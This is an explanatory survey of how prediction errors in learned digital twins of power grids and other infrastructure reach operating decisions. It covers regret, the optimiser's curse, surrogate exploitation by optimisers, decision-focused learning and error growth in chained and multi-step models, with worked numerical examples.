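# How errors in learned digital twins reach operating decisions in critical infrastructure

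## What is a learned digital twin, and where does it enter an operating decision?

A digital twin is a computer model of one particular real system, such as a power grid, an aircraft engine or a road network. It takes in measurements from that system and helps people or machines decide what to do with it. The term dates from around 2010, when engineers at NASA, the US space agency, used it in planning documents for a simulation that would mirror the life of a spacecraft or aircraft. The practice is older than the term, as weather services have long combined observations with numerical models. Operators of grids, transport systems and supply chains now also use digital twins or very similar models.

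A learned digital twin is a digital twin that engineers have at least partly trained on data, instead of writing out all of its behaviour as equations. Training can make a model much faster, or let it cover behaviour for which nobody has good equations, but it also makes the model's mistakes harder to foresee. A mistake causes harm only when someone acts on it, for example by starting a power plant, holding back a repair crew or rerouting traffic, so we begin with the path from the model to the action.

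### Twins, shadows and models

*The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024), by a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, defines a digital twin as "a set of virtual information constructs" that imitates the structure, context and behaviour of a natural, engineered or social system. Data from the real system keep the twin up to date, and people can use it to make predictions and to reach decisions that bring some benefit. Two-way interaction between the model and the system is also central to the definition.

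*Introduction to Digital Twins for the Smart Grid* (Liu and David, 2026) uses a scheme by Kritzinger and colleagues that distinguishes digital models, shadows and twins by whether data move automatically to and from the real system. In a digital model, a person moves data by hand in both directions. A digital shadow receives measurements automatically, but a person must carry any data back to the real system. In a digital twin, data flow automatically both ways. For example, a planning study loaded with last year's demand is a digital model. A control-room display that recalculates line loadings from live meters is a shadow, and it becomes a twin once it can also send new settings to the generators.

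For the National Academies, a model can count as a digital twin even if it affects the physical system only through a human operator who takes its advice. The stricter scheme calls that arrangement a digital shadow. The wider definition is more useful for tracing errors, because a dispatcher who follows bad advice opens the same circuit breaker that a bad automatic command would have opened.

Many products sold as digital twins do not meet the definition. Liu and David observe that digital shadows are often called digital twins, and that the term now covers even digital models. For example, the software company Dassault Systèmes defines its "virtual twin" as a representation of a product's whole life that starts from a 3D model. That definition mentions neither live data nor any influence on the real object.

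### What the model learns, and why operators want it

The learned part of a twin may be a surrogate model, a fast approximation of a slower simulation or calculation. To build one, engineers run the trusted calculation, called the reference solver, on many varied inputs and fit a neural network or statistical model to the results. The training data can come entirely from the solver, with no measurements from the real system.

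A forecasting model learns from records of the system, such as past demand, weather or traffic counts. In supply chains and manufacturing, engineers learn from data because the governing equations are missing or incomplete, according to the review *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026).

Hybrid twins keep the equations that engineers trust and learn only what those equations miss. They model the next state as f(x, u) + δ(x, u), where x is the present state, u is the action, f is the physical model and δ is a correction fitted to past discrepancies. How much weight the data should carry depends on the decision. The National Academies' *Virtual Representation* (2024) contrasts an aircraft-engine twin, which can rely on sensor records from a whole fleet, with a climate twin, which relies on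 physics because it has to predict decades beyond any observation.

Operators want surrogates mainly for speed. On the Danish island of Bornholm, which has about 40,000 inhabitants and 16 main substations, checking what would happen if any single line or transformer failed takes 39 separate calculations. Checking every pair of failures takes 741, and testing each pair against 100 possible combinations of demand and wind takes 74,100. An operator who wants the answers before the next meter readings arrive has 15 minutes. A neural network can evaluate many such cases at once on parallel hardware.

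A twin gains nothing from running faster than the physical system requires. Chen and colleagues note that a twin needs no machine learning if ordinary calculation already finishes in time. This is true of the existing Bornholm twin, which uses a physical solver throughout. It is a good example of the loop because every step is written out and it is easy to see where a learned part would go.

### One turn of the loop

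Sundhu, Kahraman and Chatzivasileiadis built the Bornholm twin at the Technical University of Denmark (*Digital Twin for Real-Time Security Assessment and Flexibility Activation*, 2026). One pass through it runs as follows.

1. Measure. Smart meters report active power, the power that does useful work, on each local feeder line every 15 minutes. A dead meter or a late message introduces an error here, and a swing that comes and goes within the quarter-hour may leave no trace.

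2. Estimate the present state. The twin also needs reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing work but strongly affects voltage. No reactive measurements are available, so the team assumes a fixed power factor (the ratio of useful power to total power) of 0.95 for loads and 0.99 for generation. For a load of 10 megawatts, 0.95 implies about 3.3 megavars of reactive demand. Suppose the true factor one evening is 0.98: the real figure is then about 2.0. Drawing reactive power tends to pull voltage down, so the twin's voltage comes out too low, and a real overvoltage can escape notice.

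3. Predict. The solver computes the voltage at every substation and the loading of every line, then repeats the calculation with each line or transformer removed in turn. An outdated line rating or a missing cable would corrupt the result. In a twin with a learned power-flow model, the surrogate's own approximation error would enter at this point too, and a twin that plans hours ahead would add the error of a demand or weather forecast.

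4. Choose an action. If a voltage leaves the band from 95% to 105% of its nominal value, or a line exceeds 90% of its rating, an optimiser computes the smallest adjustment of generator output that brings everything back within limits. It minimises the sum of squared changes, with a heavier penalty on active power than on reactive power. The limits are themselves part of the model and can be wrong. Each generator's ceiling is 85% of its historical maximum, which for a wind farm on a calm day is more than the wind can supply.

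5. Act. The new settings go to the generators. A command can arrive late, a plant can fail to follow it, and demand may have moved since the readings on which the command rests.

6. Measure again. The next readings show whether active power changed as planned. They contain no reactive power, so a wrong power factor survives into the next cycle unless someone compares the computed voltages with a separate voltage measurement.

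The missing reactive measurement matters because nearly all the problems Sundhu and colleagues found were overvoltages. They ran the twin over a year of operating points derived from real measurements. Voltages were too high at 1.69% of the points with demand scaled down by 20%, and at 0.68% with demand scaled up by 20%. Simulated failures of single lines and transformers pushed voltages too high at 1.42% of the points, with a peak of 108% of nominal. In the scaled-demand runs, voltages never exceeded the limit by more than one percentage point, so a modest error in reactive power could hide the excess. These results come from simulations built on measured data, so they test the calculation but not how the island's generators would respond to the commands.

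### Three routes from model to action

In the Bornholm design, the prediction feeds an optimiser. A model's output can also reach the equipment as advice to a person or as a direct command. The chance that a given error is stopped depends on the route.

A person who receives a twin's advice can reject it, and may know something that is not in the data, such as that a crew is working on a line. Liu and David distinguish two arrangements that look alike from the control room. A human-supervised twin is technically able to control the system, but its owners do not allow it to. A human-actuated twin lacks the means to control the system, so it issues work orders to people. The difference matters for safety because owners can remove the person from a human-supervised twin just by changing its permissions, whereas a human-actuated twin would first need new equipment.

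When the model feeds an optimiser, the optimiser searches for the action u that minimises a cost J(x, u) while keeping the system within its limits. It uses the model's predicted response, x = f(x₀, u), where x₀ is the estimated present state, to calculate the cost and check the limits for every candidate action. An action that meets every limit in the model can therefore still violate one on the real grid. Model predictive control, a common variant, corrects some errors by planning several steps ahead, carrying out only the first, and then planning again from new measurements.

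Direct control can even work without the search. Engineers use an optimiser to solve many cases in advance, then train a network, called a policy, to reproduce its answers. In operation, the policy maps the current state directly to an action. This is fast, but without the search there is no explicit check against the limits unless engineers add one.

Real systems combine these routes. A dispatcher may have to approve an optimiser's output, or the output may go straight to the plant. Chen and colleagues argue that approving every action is too slow for some real-time uses, and that unrestricted automatic action is inappropriate when it is uncertain whether the model is still accurate. They add that designers generally set the conditions for handing a decision to a person in advance, so those conditions do not change with the model's current reliability.

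### How researchers build and test twins

Chen and colleagues report, citing Kreuzer and colleagues, that fewer than 10% of existing digital-twin studies demonstrate a working path from the model back to the physical system. Kreuzer and colleagues examined 149 studies of twins with an AI component. Only a small portion of those studies used real-time data from a physical system, and many focused on the AI component and gave little detail about the rest of the twin. Because companies do not publish everything they run, the 10% figure is better evidence about the literature than about practice.

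Researchers commonly judge a surrogate by its accuracy on stored data, but an operator needs to know whether it leads to good decisions. According to Chen and colleagues, the link between a standard measure of error and the performance of the controlled system can be weak, which makes it hard to say what level of error is acceptable. Stored data from a well-run system also contain few examples of the abnormal or near-limit states in which a wrong decision would do the most harm, because the system spends most of its time in ordinary conditions. Good results for each component don't guarantee good results for the whole system, since errors pass from one component to the next.

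The common way to check a running twin is to feed it the actions that operators took and compare its simulated response with the measured one. This tests whether the twin matches the real system more directly than a comparison with solver output does, but it covers only the conditions that occurred. Claims about twins therefore rest on evidence of unequal strength: simulated benchmarks, replays of past events, and, least often, records of real operation that show both a decision and its consequence.

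### When conditions change

A model that passed every test can still fail later because of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in its training data and the conditions in which it is used. The shift can change how often each input x occurs, P(x), how the quantity to predict, y, depends on x, P(y|x), or both.

Suppose a model forecasts a town's electricity demand from the temperature and the hour of the day. If a heat wave brings 41°C and the training records stop at 36°C, the model has to extrapolate, even though people may respond to heat much as they always did. This is a shift to new inputs. If thousands of households put solar panels on their roofs, the town draws far less from the grid on a sunny noon at 25°C than it used to, even though the training records include many such noons. The relation between input and output has changed, which Chen and colleagues call concept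 drift.

The heat wave is easier to notice, since a simple comparison with the training records would flag it before anyone used the forecast. The solar panels leave the inputs looking normal, and their effect appears only in the forecast errors. Drift detection, the automatic search for such lasting changes, may therefore have to wait until enough errors have accumulated.

Surrogates have two advantages over forecasts. As long as the grid stays the same, the equations fix the relation between input and output, so the main danger is unfamiliar inputs. A new power line can change that relation if the surrogate does not take the grid's layout as an input. An operator who doubts a surrogate's answer can also run the reference solver on that case, if there is time. A forecast of tomorrow evening's demand has no reference solver to check it against, and the true value is known only after the power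 plants have been scheduled.

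## How does a prediction error turn into a costly decision?

A wrong prediction does harm only when it changes what someone does. Suppose a surrogate estimates the load on a line at 60% of its rating when the true load is 70%. The Bornholm twin intervenes at 90%, so it would not act in either case. An estimate of 89% when the true load is 91% is a much smaller error, but it would prevent a correction that the twin's rules require.

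Regret puts a number on the damage. Let c be the true costs, ĉ the predicted costs, and w*(ĉ) the decision that is cheapest if the predictions are right. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, define the loss from a prediction as

regret = cᵀw*(ĉ) − cᵀw*(c).

Regret is the true cost of the chosen decision minus the true cost of the best decision. The prediction affects regret only through the decision it leads to. If a traffic model doubles every travel time, the fastest route is still the fastest and the regret is zero.

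The same paper gives an example with two roads, where a single measured quantity x determines which is cheaper. Ordinary least-squares lines predicting each road's cost follow the 20 data points closely but cross in the wrong place, so a driver who trusts them takes the wrong road over a wide range of x. Another pair of lines fits the data very poorly but crosses between x = 0.8 and x = 0.9, where the cheaper road actually changes, so it picks the right road at all 20 points.

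A correction that reduces forecast error can make the decision worse. *Forecast Projection and Decision Regret* (Mukherjee and Panda, 2026) describes a battery that can buy one unit of energy in a first period and sell it in a second, with trading costs of 4. The true prices are 5 and 10, and the forecast is 7 and 14. The forecast gap of 7 exceeds the trading cost, so the battery trades and earns 10 − 5 − 4 = 1. Suppose the market caps prices at 10, so the operator trims the forecast to 7 and 10. The mean squared error falls from 10 to 2, but the forecast gap is now only 3, so the battery stays idle and earns nothing.

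Likewise, the size of a distribution shift doesn't determine whether it changes a decision. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) considers a route with a fixed cost of 1 and another whose cost varies. Adding 5 to the second route's cost under conditions where it was already more expensive is a large shift by standard statistical measures, but the best choice stays the same. A much smaller shift near the point where the two costs are equal would change it. An alarm that measures only how far the data have moved can therefore go off when the best choice is unchanged and miss a smaller shift that changes it.

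### When to pay for protection

Many operating decisions are about whether to pay for protection against an event that may not happen. Suppose protection costs C, and the event would cause a loss L if the system were unprotected. If the event has probability p, doing nothing costs pL on average, so the cost-loss rule is to protect when p exceeds C/L.

Take C = 1 and L = 10, so the threshold is 0.10. The true probability is 0.12 but the model predicts 0.08, and the operator does not act. The expected cost is 0.12 × 10 = 1.2, when protection would have cost 1, so the expected regret is 0.2. Here are some other errors with the same costs:

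| True probability | Predicted probability | Action | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.08 | none | 0.2 |
| 0.12 | 0.50 | protect | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.08 | none | 3.0 |
| 0.02 | 0.15 | protect | 0.8 |

The second prediction is off by 0.38, more than nine times the error in the first, and costs nothing. When the true and predicted probabilities fall on opposite sides of the threshold, the expected regret is |pL − C|. This depends on how far the true probability p is from the threshold, not on the size of the prediction error, so a wrong decision costs little when p is close to the threshold. Misses can also cost far more than false alarms. Needless protection wastes at most 1, while failing to protect against an event that is certain to happen wastes 9.

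These figures compare the operator with someone who knows the true probability. Many studies instead compare the operator with someone who knows what will happen, which gives larger figures. Someone with perfect foresight would pay for protection only the 12% of the time the event occurs, for an average cost of 0.12. Against that benchmark, the operator in the first row has a regret of 1.08, of which 0.88 comes from not knowing the future and 0.2 from the bad prediction. Mukherjee and Panda split regret into the same two parts and point out that a better forecasting method can reduce only the second.

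### Forecast skill and forecast value

Forecast skill compares a forecast's accuracy with that of a simple baseline. Forecast value also depends on who is using the forecast, because it depends on C and L. A standard measure is potential economic value,

V = (E_base − E_forecast) / (E_base − E_perfect),

where each E is an average expense. The baseline user has no forecast and takes the cheaper of always protecting and never protecting.

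Suppose a damaging storm arrives on 5 days in 100, and a warning system issues warnings on 10 days and catches 4 of the 5 storms. For an operator that pays C = 1 for each day of protection and loses L = 10 in each unprotected storm, never protecting costs 50 per 100 days and perfect foresight costs 5. Following the warnings costs 20, which is 10 for protection plus 10 for the missed storm. The warnings therefore deliver V = 30/45, or about 0.67, of the saving that perfect foresight would. If a second operator has the same C but L = 2, never protecting costs 10 and following the warnings costs 12. V is then −0.4, so the second operator does better to ignore the warnings. Forecasters have a good reason to publish probabilities instead of yes-or-no warnings, because each operator could then apply its own threshold.

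Predictions can also improve without leading to better decisions. *Forecast Lead Time and the Timing of Crew Deployment* (Golkar, Alves de Oliveira and Alipour, 2026) replays US power outages with and without land-surface data, such as soil moisture and foliage, in the outage model. Adding the data improved skill at predicting where outages would occur by 17.5% at a lead time of 24 hours, but did not significantly change the share of outages in counties where crews would have been waiting. Crews go to the highest-ranked counties, so better probabilities help only if they change which counties those are.

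### The optimiser's curse

An optimiser may compare thousands of plans. Even if the model is right on average about each one, choosing the plan with the lowest predicted cost introduces a bias, because that plan is likely to be one whose cost the model has underestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) called this effect the "optimizer's curse".

Suppose ten plans each cost 100, and the model's estimates of those costs have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5. The lowest of the ten errors is on average 1.54 standard deviations below zero, or about −7.7. If the plan with the lowest estimate is chosen, its estimated cost will therefore average about 92, although its true cost is 100. With 1,000 such plans, the average estimate for the chosen plan would be about 84.

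The operator in this example is disappointed and perhaps over budget, but there is no regret because every plan costs the same. Regret appears if we add an eleventh plan, the usual one, which the operator knows will cost 95. About 82% of the time, at least one of the ten uncertain estimates falls below 95, and the operator pays 100 instead of 95. The expected regret is therefore about 4.1. The curse can thus lead operators to choose a plan they know less about over a familiar one.

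The effect is weaker when the plans' true values differ. Smith and Winkler's 2007 *Correction to* their 2006 paper gives figures for three plans. If the true values are equal, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. It falls to 0.54 if they are one standard deviation apart (the 2006 paper gave 0.22). At three standard deviations it is 0.07, and the best plan ranks first 98% of the time.

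Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which combines each estimate with what the operator expected beforehand. Suppose the operator expects plan costs to vary around 100 with a standard deviation of 5, the same as the model's error. The best estimate is then halfway between 100 and the model's figure. An apparent cost of 92 becomes 96, so the usual plan at 95 is again the better choice. To apply the correction, the operator must know roughly how large the model's errors are, which is hard to estimate for a surrogate whose accuracy varies from one region to another.

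The same bias inflates the savings claimed for a new system if the model that chose the plan also estimates its benefit. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, 2026) examined 55 papers on data-driven decisions in *Management Science* and found that all but two relied on this kind of evaluation. Its theory and simulations show that large false benefits can appear even with an accurate model, randomised historical data and separate samples for training and evaluation. A saving calculated inside a digital twin therefore needs an outside check, from a reference solver or real operation.

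### Why a search ends up where the surrogate is weak

When an optimiser adjusts continuous settings, such as generator outputs, it follows the slope of the predicted cost downhill. That slope is the sum of the true cost's slope and the slope of the surrogate's error, and the optimiser cannot separate them.

Suppose moving a setting u away from zero adds u² to the true cost, so the best value is u = 0. The surrogate's error is −0.2u, which makes the predicted cost u² − 0.2u. This is lowest at u = 0.1, where the predicted cost has fallen by 0.01 but the true cost has risen by 0.01. Nobody would notice that in one setting, but each additional setting the optimiser can adjust gives it another way to exploit the error. With 500 such settings, the predicted saving is 5 and the operator pays 5 more than necessary.

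Real surrogates make this worse because their errors tend to be small near the training examples but can be large elsewhere, in either direction. A search for the lowest predicted cost moves away from places where the surrogate overestimates cost and settles where it underestimates cost. The optimiser therefore creates a distribution shift even if the physical system has not changed. Testing on examples held out from training does not reveal the problem, because they usually come from the same region as the training data.

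*HFORD* (2026), a study of components for radio chips, uses the term "optimization illusion" for a design that meets its target almost exactly according to the surrogate but misses it by a wide margin when checked with the reference solver. *Optimizing Sensor Placement for Hydrogen Leak Detection in Enclosed Infrastructure* (2026) reports a similar failure. In preliminary runs, the optimiser moved to sensor layouts unlike those in the training data, and the surrogate's score for the chosen layout was off by 0.11 when checked against a fluid-dynamics simulation, which was enough to make the layout effectively useless.

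Prediction errors did less damage in *Deep Learning-Accelerated Surrogate Optimization for High-Dimensional Well Control in Stress-Sensitive Reservoirs* (2026). The plans in three cases differed noticeably from the physics-based answer, mainly where they lay near or beyond the edge of the training data. Even these plans stayed near the best region and were good starting points for the slower simulation. All three studies are simulated benchmarks, and none involves a running power or transport network. The studies support using a surrogate to find candidate plans and a reference solver to check or finish them.

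Another remedy is a trust region, which keeps the search close to the training data but may exclude the best plan. Sometimes no plan inside the region satisfies the learned limit. In that case, *Optimization with Dynamic Constraint Learning (DCL)* (2026) allows a violation but adds a penalty for it.

### Hard limits and slack

A small prediction error causes only a small loss when the cost is smooth and there are no limits, but hard limits can make the same error expensive. The cheapest plan usually runs some line, pipe or warehouse at its limit, because using any spare capacity there would lower the cost further. If the predicted flow on a line is at its 100-megawatt limit and the surrogate's errors are symmetric, the true flow exceeds the limit half the time. With ten lines at their limits and independent errors, all ten flows stay within their limits only about once in a thousand times.

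Someone then has to repair the plan, and the cost of the repair belongs in the regret. *Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning via Neural Optimization Layers for Edge Selection* (2026) gives a formula for this:

regret = F(corr(x; u); u) − F(x*(u); u).

Here x is the plan, u is the true state of affairs, F is the cost, and x*(u) is the best plan given the truth. The function corr adjusts the plan to respect the true limits and leaves a feasible plan unchanged. On a power grid, this correction may be a late change to generator outputs. Its cost need not depend on the size of the error, since a one-megawatt overload may require starting another power plant.

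Operators can absorb small prediction errors by leaving slack, an unused margin below the limit. Suppose a line has a limit of 100 megawatts, and the error in its predicted flow is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1 megawatt. Correcting an overload costs 1,000, and each megawatt of cheap power kept off the line costs 20 per hour. If the operator decides once an hour and plans for the full 100 megawatts, the expected correction cost is 500 per hour. Planning for 98 megawatts costs 40 per hour in unused cheap power but cuts the chance of an overload to 2.3%, so the expected total is about 63 per hour. Planning for 96 megawatts would raise the total to about 80, because the extra slack costs another 40 and saves only about 23 in corrections. Companies face a similar tradeoff when they decide how much safety stock to keep in a warehouse.

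Limits also affect what a model should predict. Liu explains that if costs are linear and the limits are known, an accurate average is enough for an optimiser. The average is no longer enough when the uncertain quantity is part of a limit. If demand will be either 90 or 110 megawatts with equal probability, a forecast of 100 gets the average exactly right, but a plan to supply exactly 100 falls short half the time. If a shortage costs much more than a surplus, the operator should plan for 110.

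### Training a model on regret

Decision-focused learning trains a model to reduce the regret of the decisions that follow from its predictions, instead of the prediction error. Regret is hard to train on because training works by making small changes that reduce the loss, and a small change in a prediction almost never changes the regret. Say one road takes 10 minutes and another takes 12, and let g be the predicted time for the second road minus the predicted time for the first. Regret is 0 minutes for any positive g and 2 minutes for any negative g, so a small change in g affects regret only if it changes the sign of g.

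Elmachtoub and Grigas replace regret with a loss called SPO+, which is never smaller than the regret and has a slope that training can use. In the two-road case it equals max(0, 2 − 2g). At g = −0.5, where the model picks the wrong road, the loss is 3. It falls steadily as g rises and reaches zero at g = 1, half the true difference. Training therefore keeps adjusting the model after it already picks the right road, which leaves some margin for error.

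SPO+, a decision-focused training method, was tested in simulations on finding the cheapest path through a small grid with 40 links. When a straight-line model suited the data, ordinary least squares did about as well as SPO+, and slightly better with noisy data. As the true relation became more curved, SPO+ generally did best. Liu describes the same pattern in theory. When a model is too simple to be accurate everywhere, decision-focused training helps by making it accurate where the decision changes. If the model can represent the true relation, ordinary training may learn faster because it uses information that is lost when training on regret.

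The main objection to training a model purely on regret is that it ties the model to one decision and one set of costs and limits. *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (Lee, Jin and Lee, 2026) provides a theoretical reason for this objection and a test of it. For smooth problems in which the same limits stay binding, the paper proves that the slope of regret is the prediction error with the parts that cannot change the decision removed and the rest rescaled by how sharply the cost curves. Training purely on regret therefore leaves those parts uncorrected, and they may start to matter if the limits later change.

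Their test used a similar simulated grid. They trained models for trips between one pair of corners and then used them, without retraining, for trips between the other pair, with some links running in a different direction. PEAR is their own method and LAVA is a competing decision-focused one. The figures are for the most curved cost relation and give regret as a percentage of the lowest possible cost:

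| Training method | Original trip | New trip |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (squared error) | 15.4 | 14.0 |
| PEAR | 4.2 | 21.4 |
| SPO+ | 4.4 | 43.4 |
| LAVA | 6.2 | 123.4 |

With the least curved relation, SPO+ barely improved on ordinary training on the original trip, with a regret of 0.12% against 0.14%. On the new trip, its regret was 9.38%, while that of ordinary training stayed at 0.14%. But changing the limits does not always reverse the ranking. In a second task, choosing items to fit a weight limit, Lee and colleagues cut the limit from 50% to 30% of the total weight. With the most curved relation, PEAR and SPO+ still had less than half the regret of ordinary training.

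Results on market data are less favourable. Mukherjee and Panda replayed 1,158 days of India's day-ahead electricity market for a 1-megawatt, 4-megawatt-hour battery. The best of five decision-focused models had a regret of about 290,000 rupees a year, compared with 317,000 for the simple regression it started from. An average of three statistical forecasts did better than both, at 243,000. The gap between the average and the best decision-focused model is only about 0.7% of the profit available with perfect foresight, but its confidence interval excludes zero. On 53 later days, when 62% of prices were at the cap, none of the five models beat the regression or the average, though most of the differences from the average were too uncertain to show which was better.

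The replay also shows how a later processing step can make a minor forecast error costly. A battery earns money from price differences within the day, so a forecast that is too high by a similar amount all day barely affects its schedule, and regret training does little to correct it. In the first year, one version with limited training predicted prices about 2,450 rupees per megawatt-hour too high on average. Trimming these forecasts to the price cap flattened the peaks, as in the two-period example. The high forecasts and the trimming together accounted for 77% of that version's extra regret compared with the regression. More training reduced the average error to about 430 rupees per megawatt-hour.

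Some research tries to make decision-focused learning depend less on a single fixed decision. *Structured Differentiable Optimization for Efficient Decision-focused Learning in Power Systems* (2026) trains forecasts on the outcome of a whole sequence of grid decisions, including later corrections to the first plan. In *Online Decision-Focused Learning*, Capitaine, Haddouche and colleagues (2025) observe that existing studies assumed fixed data and an unchanging objective, and they propose methods that keep learning as both change. They test these methods on a simulated item-selection task. Decision-focused learning is also weak at handling rare, very expensive events. In *Gen-DFL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) note that it has struggled when decisions are sensitive to risk, so they train on samples of unfavourable outcomes.

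Decision-focused learning looks most useful when a decision recurs under stable rules and the model is too simple to fit the data well. A grid operator's demand forecast rarely meets these conditions, because the same forecast may guide reserves, trading and maintenance, each with different costs. Training the model for one of these decisions could make its forecasts worse for the others. The operator can still train candidate models in the ordinary way and compare their regret on each decision.

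## Why do errors grow when models are chained, run forward or retrained on their own effects?

The examples so far follow one prediction to one decision, but in a working twin most predictions go into another calculation first. A weather forecast feeds a demand model, an estimate for 1 p.m. is the starting point for the estimate for 2 p.m., and the results of today's decisions become next year's training data. An error that would be harmless by itself can grow along any of these paths, although it can also shrink.

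### Errors passed from module to module

Engineers often build a twin from modules, with the output of one serving as the input to the next. Najafi and Mirzaei (2026), in *Optimal sequential decision-making for error propagation mitigation in digital twins*, point out that a small error early in such a chain can spread to the twin's final estimates and control suggestions. How much of it arrives depends on the sensitivity of each later module, which is the change in its output per unit change in its input. If module i adds an error εᵢ and has sensitivity sᵢ, the error at the end of a chain of n modules is approximately

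e ≈ ε₁·s₂·s₃·…·sₙ + ε₂·s₃·…·sₙ + … + εₙ.

When models are chained, each error is multiplied by the combined sensitivity of the modules after it. This is a first-order approximation, so it holds for small errors but not for one that pushes a later module past a threshold.

Suppose a temperature forecast feeds a demand model, which feeds a surrogate for power flow. On a hot afternoon the forecast is 2°C too low. Demand rises by 25 megawatts per degree, and 30% of any extra demand flows over one particular line. The temperature error alone makes the predicted flow 2 × 25 × 0.3 = 15 megawatts too low. If the demand model also underpredicts demand by 20 megawatts, that lowers the predicted flow by another 6, and the surrogate's error lowers it by 4 more. The total error is 25 megawatts, and a perfect surrogate would remove only 4 of them.

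Independent errors partly cancel. If three independent errors have standard deviations of 15, 6 and 4, their sum has a standard deviation of √(15² + 6² + 4²), or about 17. If the errors always rise and fall together, it is 25. A heat wave beyond any in the training records could push the errors up together, because the weather model may underestimate the peak, the demand model was not trained on so much air conditioning, and the surrogate was trained on few examples of such high flows. The difference is larger in longer chains. The sum of sixteen errors, each with a standard deviation of 1 megawatt, has a standard deviation of 4 megawatts if they are independent and 16 if they rise and fall together.

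A shared cause can make the errors in different modules add up or cancel, depending on whether it pushes them in the same direction. Tests of each module on its own can't show which will happen. If a calculation multiplies two inputs, as in an estimate of wildfire ignition risk, and both are 20% too high, the result is 44% too high.

### Tracing uncertainty to a module

An operator who wants a more accurate twin needs to know which submodel to improve. *Quantifying and Attributing Submodel Uncertainty in Stochastic Simulation Models and Digital Twins* (Ghasemloo, Eckman and Li, 2026) proposes a method that does not require calculating sensitivities. The method refits each submodel many times on resampled training data, or draws plausible versions of it from a Bayesian model, and then runs the whole simulation with different combinations of these versions. The spread of the results gives an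 interval for the predicted quantity. Regression trees divide that spread among the submodels by repeatedly splitting the results into groups according to which version of a submodel was used.

Their first test was an artificial simulation with a known average output of 49.13. It had two random inputs and two functions, and the team fitted each of these four submodels to 50 observations. They repeated the experiment 100 times:

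| Uncertainty included | Intervals containing the true average | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation noise only | 61% | 20.5 |
| Noise and fitted inputs | 82% | 36.1 |
| Noise and all four submodels | 87% | 38.6 |

Intervals based on noise alone are too narrow because rerunning a simulation with the same wrong submodel gives the same wrong average. In one case with two inputs, most of the uncertainty came from one input and the function applied to it. That input varied only a quarter as much as the other, but its function includes a seventh power, which magnifies small errors.

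The second test used a twin of a contact centre with two groups of customers and three groups of experts. The twin predicted waiting times for the second customer group from 18 starting points in a nine-hour day. With conventional statistical submodels, the main sources of uncertainty were that group's arrivals, patience and service times. When Ghasemloo and colleagues used Bayesian methods, with neural networks for the routing decisions, the largest source was the submodel that assigns a waiting customer to a newly free expert. The scores therefore depend on both the system and how engineers built its twin.

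The method scores each submodel by how much its plausible versions disagree, and it does not assume that submodels are independent. A submodel can therefore get a low score when all its versions share the same wrong assumption. A separate check, which compares the twin's average prediction with observed results, showed that both versions of the twin predicted waits that were too short. The "observed" results came from a more complete simulation, so the method has not yet been tested on a real contact centre or a power grid.

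### A model run forward on its own predictions

To forecast many steps ahead, a model often predicts one step, takes that prediction as its new starting point, and repeats. This is a chain in which every module is the same model. A simple equation describes the error:

e(t+1) = a·e(t) + b.

Here a is the factor by which each step multiplies the existing error, and b is the new error that each step adds. If the forecast starts from a perfect measurement and b is 1%, the error grows as follows:

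| Steps | a = 0.9 | a = 1.0 | a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.7% | 6% | 7.7% |
| 12 | 7.2% | 12% | 21% |
| 24 | 9.2% | 24% | 88% |
| 48 | 9.9% | 48% | 960% |

After six steps the three models look similar. With a = 0.9 the error levels off at b/(1 − a), which is 10%. With a = 1.1 it keeps growing until it reaches a physical limit that the equation leaves out. A one-step accuracy test measures only b. With a = 1.1, halving b would cut the 24-step error from 88% to 44%, but reducing a to 1.0 would cut it to 24%.

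Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this result. If the one-step error is never more than Δ, the error after n steps is at most

Δ(1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹).

K is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the difference between two states. The bound holds with either the model's K or the real system's, so the smaller one can be used. If K is below 1, the error never exceeds Δ/(1 − K). If K is 1, the bound grows linearly with the number of steps, and if K is above 1, it grows exponentially. Asadi and colleagues also show that no smaller bound holds for all deterministic linear models.

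Errors can grow at different rates for different quantities in the same model. In *Sequential Physics-Constrained Neural Operator Forward Modeling for the Norne Reservoir System*, Etienam, Yang and colleagues (2026) built surrogates for a simulated oil and gas field and ran them forward for 30 steps, covering 3,298 days. They measured accuracy with R², the share of the variation that a model reproduces. For a surrogate trained only on single steps, R² fell to about 0.96 for oil but 0.38 for gas. Gas moves through the rock in sharp fronts, where small errors tend to grow. The team estimates that each step multiplies existing gas errors by about 1.15. If each step also added a new error of constant size, the total after 30 steps would be about 435 times that size, compared with 30 times if errors carried forward without growing.

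A surrogate trained on its own multi-step forecasts, with a penalty for violating the physical equations, kept R² for gas above 0.90. This comparison changed both the training and the physics penalty, so it does not show how much each contributed. One-step training leads to a distribution shift because the model learns only from correct starting states but in use receives its own slightly wrong predictions.

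### When the worst case is too pessimistic

The constant K describes error growth for the worst state and the worst direction of error. *Adaptive Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Data and Model Fusion* (2026) notes that such a constant is a global worst case, not the system's typical rate of error growth. Real errors may grow more slowly because they can point in directions that the system damps, and errors from different steps can partly cancel.

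Estimates of error growth can far exceed the growth that occurs. Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, simulated seven kinds of network with 50 nodes each. They estimated amplification factors ranging from 8.7 per step for a simple chain to 225 for a network in which every node connects to every other. Even a factor of 8.7 would multiply an error by about 10³⁰ over 32 steps. But the median squared error at step 32 was 0.0005 or less for every kind of network, and had barely changed since step 4.

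However, a small median error did not guarantee stability. Song and Cai recorded diverging forecasts in all three repeats on scale-free networks, which have a few highly connected nodes. They recorded none on the fully connected network, even though its estimated factor was about nine times as high. On networks whose links changed over time, models trained with fixed links had 11 times the squared error of models trained with changing links. A power grid's connections also change when operators open and close switches, but the study did not simulate a grid.

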